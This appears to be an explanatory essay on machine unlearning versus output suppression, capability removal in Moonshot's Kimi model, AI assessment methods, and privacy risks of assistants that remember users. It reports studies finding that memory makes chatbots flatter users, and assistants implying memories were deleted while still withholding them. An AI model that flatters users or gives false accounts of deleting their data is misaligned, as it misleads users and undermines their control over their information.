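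This also undermines a defence that AI companies might try in court. A company accused of copying an artist could retrain its model without her work, show that it still produces a similar picture, and argue that her work was not the cause. But the remaining data may include other people's copies or adaptations of her work. If the retrained model did not produce a similar picture, that would prove little either, because chance in training can make two models trained on the same data give quite different outputs. Musicians now face similar claims from AI firms, which say they can remove music from a model after training, according to Houghton (2026) in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*.

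In safety, the difficulty is deciding what to remove. A few items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, may be dangerous enough to leave out altogether. But dangerous knowledge often builds on ordinary knowledge, so removing everything that could contribute to making a toxic molecule would mean removing high-school chemistry too. How much a model helps also depends on what its user already knows, since a single harmless fact could be all that one person lacks.

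### Why a filter may have to keep what it hides

A filter must be able to recognise the content it blocks. To keep someone's phone number out of every answer, the operator needs a copy of the number to compare the answers with. To block pictures of Spider-Man, the operator needs a filter that can identify him, probably one trained on pictures of him. Removing Spider-Man from the image model might therefore still leave information about him in the system, in the filter.

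A company that is asked to forget a person may thus have to store her data so that it can continue to hide it. Facebook ran into this problem before generative AI, when it asked victims of people who spread intimate images without consent to upload the images so that it could find and delete other copies. A company can reduce the risk by storing a coded fingerprint instead of the original, but simple fingerprints only catch close copies, and a chatbot can express the same fact in many ways.

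### When each is necessary, and when it is enough

The 2024 version of the paper proposes asking whether removal is necessary and whether it is sufficient for any given legal or policy aim, then asking the same two questions about suppression. The answers differ across its examples.

| | Removal | Output suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Material that a model must never train on, such as child sexual abuse images | Fake intimate images, or outputs that resemble a protected character or real personal data |
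| Not necessary | Personal data that the company may lawfully process in that jurisdiction | Complaints only about consent to training |
| Possibly sufficient | Depends on what a court or regulator considers reasonable in that field | Depends on the same judgement |
| Not sufficient | Fake intimate images that a model can make without real ones in its training data | Harmful uses of harmless outputs |

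The test is useful mainly because it makes people specify what they want. "Delete my data" could mean "you should not have used it" or "nobody should see it". These call for different measures, and some cases call for both.

Since suppression will always let some things through, Cooper and colleagues advise judges and regulators to consider whether a developer made reasonable best efforts. A regulator might expect a company to remove the data it can find and suppress related outputs. If the company did so and the model still produced something similar, the regulator would ask whether the company then took reasonable steps to fix the problem, rather than impose a massive fine. One way to judge a filter is to test how hard it is to extract the hidden information.

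This is sensible where perfect results are impossible. It is also convenient for developers, and roughly half of the paper's authors held positions at Google or Microsoft. Without agreed tests, "reasonable" could come to mean whatever companies already do. The paper leaves it to the courts and regulators in each field to set these standards.

### The case for unlearning, and the Kimi test

The best-known statement of the opposing view is in the interim international scientific report on AI safety, prepared for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. As Cooper and colleagues quote it, unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including ones that would help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This claim is fairly modest, and Cooper and colleagues accept that a method can help without being complete. They disagree more about whether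 a developer can pick out a capability and remove it without affecting the rest of the model.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error, while trying to keep the model's general coding skills.

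Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%, so the cuts undid only a sixth of the improvement since then. The released model also came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of general coding.

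That is roughly what one would expect from the paper. Hacking draws on general programming skill, and a model that keeps that skill can work out much of what the missing data would have taught it. However, this was not a test of the gold standard. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in the later stages of training. If so, it kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking, and filtering the data from the start might have worked better.

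The cuts also look better when judged by Moonshot's own aim, which was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model scored 85.7%. The released model did not beat that score, as the uncut version would have, so a partial method was enough for this limited goal.

Cooper and colleagues predict that unlearning methods are unlikely to improve much soon and will probably never fully achieve what policymakers want. The Kimi result does little to weaken either prediction. New evidence also supports them, since researchers at Microsoft and UMass recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

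Still, the prediction about the near future is less secure than the argument about the mismatches. That argument depends on what removal and suppression mean, so it would hold however good the methods became, but it isn't evidence of how fast they will improve. Cheaper training would make removal more practical, and better filters would let less through. Filtering data before training seems the most promising route, because the developer doesn't have to find anything inside the parameters, but it does nothing for models that already exist.

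At the 2025 meeting, one expert objected to any reliance on suppression. People can break through filters, so on this view what a model stores matters even if its outputs don't normally reveal it. The objection is hard to answer for open-weight models, because the developer loses control of the filters once people download the parameters.

### How regulators and legal scholars have used the paper

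The Future of Privacy Forum organised that meeting, which brought the paper's argument to data protection regulators from around the world. Cooper and Ken Ziyu Liu, another first author, were among the four academic researchers who took part. Gray and Smith list the same four mismatches in their summary. They take no position on whether a model contains personal data in the legal sense, which would largely determine how far Article 17 applies. One expert suggested considering alternatives to unlearning, such as paying or crediting people for their data.

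In *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 article in a Columbia law journal, the legal scholars Hutson, Whitney and Conrad try to turn the paper's criticism into a working policy. They cite the paper throughout and thank both Bogen and Cooper for their guidance. They agree that unlearning is only a partial remedy, but they see more use for it in enforcement than the paper does. US regulators can already demand that a company delete an entire model built on improperly obtained data. The scholars want the remedy to be proportionate to the harm, with targeted unlearning for lesser violations and model deletion for the gravest.

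They also suggest that companies combine methods, using removal with strong guarantees for legally significant deletion requests and cheaper filters for everyday protection. Removal would leave a record that an auditor could check. But they warn that a company may satisfy the letter of a deletion law this way while its model still reveals information about the person who requested deletion. They caution regulators against accepting an incomplete technical fix in place of accountability.

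## Assessing AI systems and governing assistants that remember their users

A hiring tool or an ad auction can work as intended and still do harm, because its effects depend on who uses it and what the institution does with its output. CDT's AI Governance Lab therefore favours a sociotechnical approach, studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it and the conditions in which it operates.

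Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, gives the example of an AI healthcare system whose developers worked with social scientists on an open-ended study of what happened when a hospital adopted it. They found that nurses played an important part in interpreting the system's recommendations and communicating them to others. Checking the accuracy of the system's predictions would not have revealed this, and a hospital that ignored the nurses' role might install an accurate system that nobody had time to act on.

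Bogen's advice would change a developer's work from the planning stage onwards. The team would include people who know the field, such as former ward staff, and would consider harms that build up slowly as well as immediate errors. During design, the team would consult and pay people affected by the product. In testing, it would observe how people actually use the system. After launch, it would keep asking for feedback and tell the people it consulted what it had changed. Bogen wants companies to commit to using this feedback even when doing so seems to go against their immediate interests. That commitment is probably the hardest part to achieve voluntarily.

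### What an assessment can establish

People use terms such as "audit", "impact assessment" and "red-teaming" interchangeably, although they may want quite different things. Bogen classifies assessments by how broad the question is and how independent the assessor is. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. She recommends using a wide range of testers, free to choose their own approach, to discover unforeseen harms, but a few specialists with a fixed procedure may do better at checking a particular safeguard.

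| Breadth | Example | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Interviews with people the system may affect | Finding harms nobody has listed | Hard to tell whether the search was thorough |
| Structured | Review against a list of human rights | Covering the known kinds of harm | May miss harms outside the list |
| Focused | Study of a system's effect on elections | Understanding one harm in depth | Leaves other harms unexamined |
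| Specific | Comparison of two groups' pass rates | Triggering action at a set threshold | May measure the wrong thing precisely |

Suppose a hiring tool passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The adverse impact ratio, which is the women's pass rate divided by the men's, is 0.6. A regulator can set a minimum ratio and act when a tool falls below it. But the ratio does not explain the gap, and it leaves out women who never saw the job ad. For reasons like these, Bogen warns against settling on a metric too early.

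More independent assessors often have less access. A company's own staff can examine the system and the decisions behind it before launch, but the company controls what they ask and publish. An outside firm with little stake in the result can verify the company's claims if the company opens its records. Fully independent researchers choose their own questions and report what they find, but they may have to work without internal access, as the researchers who bought test ads on Facebook did.

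Critics object that broad assessments are slow, expensive and hard to standardise, and Bogen accepts much of this. They also say exploratory work often lacks proper sampling or experimental controls and can take resources away from fixing known problems. A company can also steer the inquiry away from its own products' worst risks, then cite the exercise as a reason to launch. In response, Bogen recommends matching the method to the goal and disclosing the methods, the assumptions and the version of the system tested. She also wants assessors to decide before a test which results would cause concern. These rules would make broad assessments easier to judge but would not make them cheap, and Bogen treats adequate time and funding as a condition of doing the work properly.

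Outside assessment has since become popular with AI companies. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside leading AI labs. According to Broadband Breakfast, Bogen said in September 2026 that such evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A CDT paper she co-wrote that month warned that assessors could come to serve the companies they assess, and that the rules could shield large companies from smaller rivals. It also noted that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights.

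### How an assistant is personalised

An assistant that remembers its users is especially hard to assess because the same model can give two people different answers to the same question. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) explains the main ways this happens.

A language model responds to the text in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Most personalisation works by adding information about the user to that text. Users add some of it themselves, for example by mentioning their neighbourhood when they ask about restaurants. The software also resends earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each new message so that the model can follow the conversation. Many assistants let users write standing instructions, such as a preferred tone, which the software adds to every request.

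Long-term memory carries information from one conversation to the next. The software may save whole transcripts, summarise them, or extract facts such as the names of family members, and it stores this information outside the model. It saves some details when the user asks and selects others automatically.

The software then has to find the relevant memories. In retrieval-augmented generation, it searches stored documents or past conversations and adds the best matches to the user's request. The search can compare meanings as well as words by converting each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

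Suppose a woman tells her assistant in March that a bad back stops her from sitting for long. In June she asks it to find a flight to Japan. The two messages share few words, but sitting and long flights are related, so the software may retrieve the March note and add it to her request. The model then suggests breaking the journey in Singapore, but she doesn't see the note that led to the suggestion.

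User modelling is harder to inspect. Another model analyses someone's behaviour and produces a profile of their likely preferences, often as a long string of numbers. Even the developer may struggle to say which traits the profile captures, so showing it to users or letting them correct it is difficult.

Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. They mostly do this to adapt it to a profession or an organisation, but Sampson and Bogen think it conceivable that developers will do it for individuals. Deleting what a model has learned this way raises all the problems of machine unlearning.

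### The comparison with social media

Bogen's July 2025 guest essay, *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, compares the incentives behind assistants' memory features with those that shaped social media. Platforms collected data to make posts and ads more "relevant", and the results included manipulation and discrimination. AI companies need a lot of money for computing power, and personal data can help them earn it. Their assistants may also learn more intimate details than social networks do, since people use them for everything from work to therapy.

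Bogen argues that a company has reason to collect this data even if it sells no ads. Language models are fairly interchangeable, so users might easily switch to a better one, but they may hesitate to leave an assistant that has learned their habits.

The comparison is less exact for subscriptions. A social network can show more ads to someone who stays longer, while a subscriber who asks more questions costs the company more to serve. But the company still wants that person to renew, and flattery may help. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which people rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the models that gave them again. It also reports a 38-person study by MIT and Penn State, which found that memory made chatbots more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear.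 The second study is small, but together the findings suggest that companies could profit from a harmful effect of memory.

CDT returned to these incentives in January 2026 with *Risky Business*, a paper on Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (CDT, 2026). According to CDT's *January U.S. Newsletter* (2026), the paper found that relying on advertising encourages companies to maximise engagement and data collection.

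As of 6 December 2026, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot show ads in the chat, and Google shows them in its search engine's AI answers, according to Zoltan (2026), *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*. Meta uses people's conversations with Meta AI to target ads on Facebook and Instagram. Google's Gemini app, Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity show no ads.

*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ChatGPT shows ads on its Free and Go plans and chooses them by the topic of the current conversation, not by past chats or memories. This is a meaningful limit, but it may not keep memory out of advertising entirely. Sampson and Bogen had warned that personalisation blurs the line between ads based on what is on the screen and ads based on a person's past behaviour, because past behaviour now helps determine what is on the screen. If the assistant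 mentions the woman's bad back while planning her flight, an ad system that chooses ads using the assistant's answers could show her a lumbar cushion without accessing her stored memories. An ad system that used only her questions would avoid this.

Information can also reach advertisers less visibly. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports tests by the Spanish research institute IMDEA in which 80.8% of third-party services remained active after the user rejected cookies. A chat's title alone can reveal that the user asked about an illness or a divorce.

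### What happens when a user deletes a memory

Bogen's team also tested whether users could delete what assistants had stored about them. She writes that the controls behaved unpredictably. Sometimes a memory disappeared on request. At other times the assistant indicated that it was gone, and only further questioning revealed that the system still had the information and was withholding it, which in the unlearning debate is called output suppression rather than deletion.

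The essay does not include the transcripts or the number of tests the team ran. One reader commented that they tried and failed to reproduce the result in ChatGPT. The result could also have another explanation, since the fact may still have been in the current conversation or an older transcript. A chatbot's account of its own storage is poor evidence because models can invent explanations when questioned. A stronger test would delete the fact and its source conversation, open a new chat, and compare the answers with those from an account that never had the fact.

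Still, the finding is plausible given how these systems store data. Bogen points out that a memory and the conversation it came from are separate records, so a user may have to delete both. Summaries or a user model may contain further copies. xAI instructed Grok never to confirm to users that it had changed or forgotten a memory. Bogen considers this a stopgap for the difficulty of making sure that a system has forgotten something. The instruction prevents false assurances, but users cannot find out from the assistant whether deletion worked.

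Other research shows how much there may be to delete. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined what ChatGPT stores, how faithfully, and whether the user or the system has more control. The study covered 2,050 memories from 80 people, and the system had created 96% of them without an explicit request, according to CJR. About 28% contained information that EU law classes as sensitive. The figures come from an older model, GPT-4o, and don't show who can remove the memories, though people are unlikely to delete a memory they don't know about.

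*A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions and assistants, found that some products record only what the user said, while others also record what the system inferred about the user or the relationship. The study also describes a memory component called Ombre Brain that lets unimportant memories fade, but moves them to an archive instead of erasing them. "Forgetting" in such a product means that a memory is less likely to come up, which is much weaker than most people would expect.

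Design choices could make deletion more reliable. A company could, for instance, link every summary to its source so that deleting the source also deletes the summary, though whatever else the summary contained would be lost too. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the reliability of deletion as a research question alongside the usefulness of personalisation and the risk that someone extracts private data.

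### The risk of pooling information

Bogen and Ruchika Joshi, a colleague at the Lab, have since written a report on how AI systems remember and act on personal data. According to George Washington University's *Personalization vs. Privacy* (2026), they argue that decisions made now will determine whether memory strengthens trust and user control or entrenches privacy problems. Their January 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review*, *What AI "remembers" about you is privacy's next frontier*, begins with Google's Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a person's Gmail, photos, and search and YouTube histories. They accept that such features may be useful but want more preparation for the risks.

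People ordinarily tell different things to their doctor, their employer and their bank, but a single AI assistant may receive all of it. In a 2025 essay, Bogen imagines someone who uses an assistant to draft work emails, interpret blood tests and plan a budget. She asks what would stop it from using all of that information when the person wants career advice, or when an AI agent negotiates with a life insurer on their behalf.

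A chatbot's memory can harm users even without a leak or bad intentions. The Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026) quotes its chief AI scientist, Josh Joseph, on a user who mentions in passing that money is tight. Weeks later, the chatbot steers the user towards better-paid jobs and away from ones that might suit them better, and the user has no way of knowing why.

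Discrimination can arise in the same way. Sampson and Bogen give the example of a disabled person who asks an assistant for explanations in plain language. The assistant should provide them, but it may make assumptions about the person's ability and recommend less demanding work. The request then acts as a proxy for disability, as lacrosse did for sex in hiring.

Sampson and Bogen's main remedy is to separate information by purpose. Someone who mentions a health condition when asking a chatbot about symptoms should be able to keep that information out of advertising and unrelated answers. Separating it is easier in a database with a column for diagnoses than in ordinary conversation. "I need Thursdays off for chemotherapy" contains both scheduling and medical information, and an assistant that hid the whole sentence might book a meeting on Thursday. A workable system would have to keep the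 scheduling constraint available and restrict the reason for it.

They also want people to be able to see and limit how a system uses their data. An assistant can make this simpler by letting people ask in ordinary language what it remembers, but developers have to do extra engineering to make sure it carries out requests to change or forget something. Controls are not enough, because nobody can manage privacy settings across dozens or hundreds of services. This is a strong argument for protective defaults, which would cover people who never open the settings, and for legal limits on what companies may do with the data.

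### The case for personalisation

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, defended personalisation in May 2026. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* cites Bogen and Joshi's article as an example of anxieties about AI memory.

Castro argues that autonomy depends on being able to act as well as on being free from influence. People have far more options than they can examine, so a tool that narrows the options can give them more practical control. Memory also saves them from explaining their accessibility needs or the history of a project every time. He points out that people regularly complain when software forgets their preferences.

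Castro also sees a recurring "privacy panic". In the 2000s, campaigners warned that shop loyalty cards and radio tags in products would lead to mass surveillance. Most people came to accept loyalty cards, and companies used the tags mainly for tasks such as stock control and toll collection. He concludes that policymakers should "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself". He warns that strict rules can burden small firms more than large ones, and that constant requests for permission make products tiresome without giving people much real control.

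The two sides agree on some points. Castro wants users to be able to see, change and delete what an assistant remembers, and Sampson and Bogen also think that leaving every privacy decision to the user is ineffective. Castro's proposal to let people take their data to a rival service would address Bogen's worry about lock-in, though it would also give a second company a sensitive profile of the user.

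They differ over whether to restrict uses of memory in advance or wait for evidence of harm. Castro's approach protects useful features that a broad rule might ban by mistake. But it works only if somebody can detect the harm, and the person who got skewed career advice would see nothing to report. His historical examples are also selective. Worries about personalised advertising did not simply fade. Researchers found skewed ad delivery on Facebook, and the government obtained a settlement. The popularity of assistants with memory also does not show that users accept every use of their data, particularly uses they cannot see. The case for restricting some uses in advance is therefore strongest where the stakes are high and the influence is hard to notice, such as in work, insurance and health.

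### Testing an assistant with a memory

Either approach would need better tests. Bogen's essay points out that standard safety tests examine a model by itself or with its tools, but the risks of personalisation come from combining the model with years of information about a person. A model could pass these tests and still treat someone badly because of something in their history.

Outsiders could adapt the method of the Facebook ad experiments. They might set up pairs of accounts with identical histories, except that one account in each pair once mentioned using a wheelchair, and then use every account to ask the assistant for career advice. If the assistant recommended lower-paid jobs to the accounts that mentioned a wheelchair across several hundred pairs, the stored detail would be the likely cause.

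This would be a specific and highly independent assessment in Bogen's scheme, but it would miss a lot, because invented histories are shorter and tidier than real ones and the test could not show whether people follow the advice. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on assessment, Bogen recommends combining technical work with research on how people and institutions interact with a system. For assistants, that would mean interviewing users and, with their consent, examining their real conversations.

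Companies hold those conversations and may not want to share them. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of several researchers who were studying personalised ads and misinformation. It said they had violated users' privacy, which the researchers disputed. Privacy is a more serious obstacle with assistants, because people confide in them. A company could run the analysis on its own servers and release only totals, but outsiders would then have to trust its figures, as they do with Meta's reports on ad delivery.
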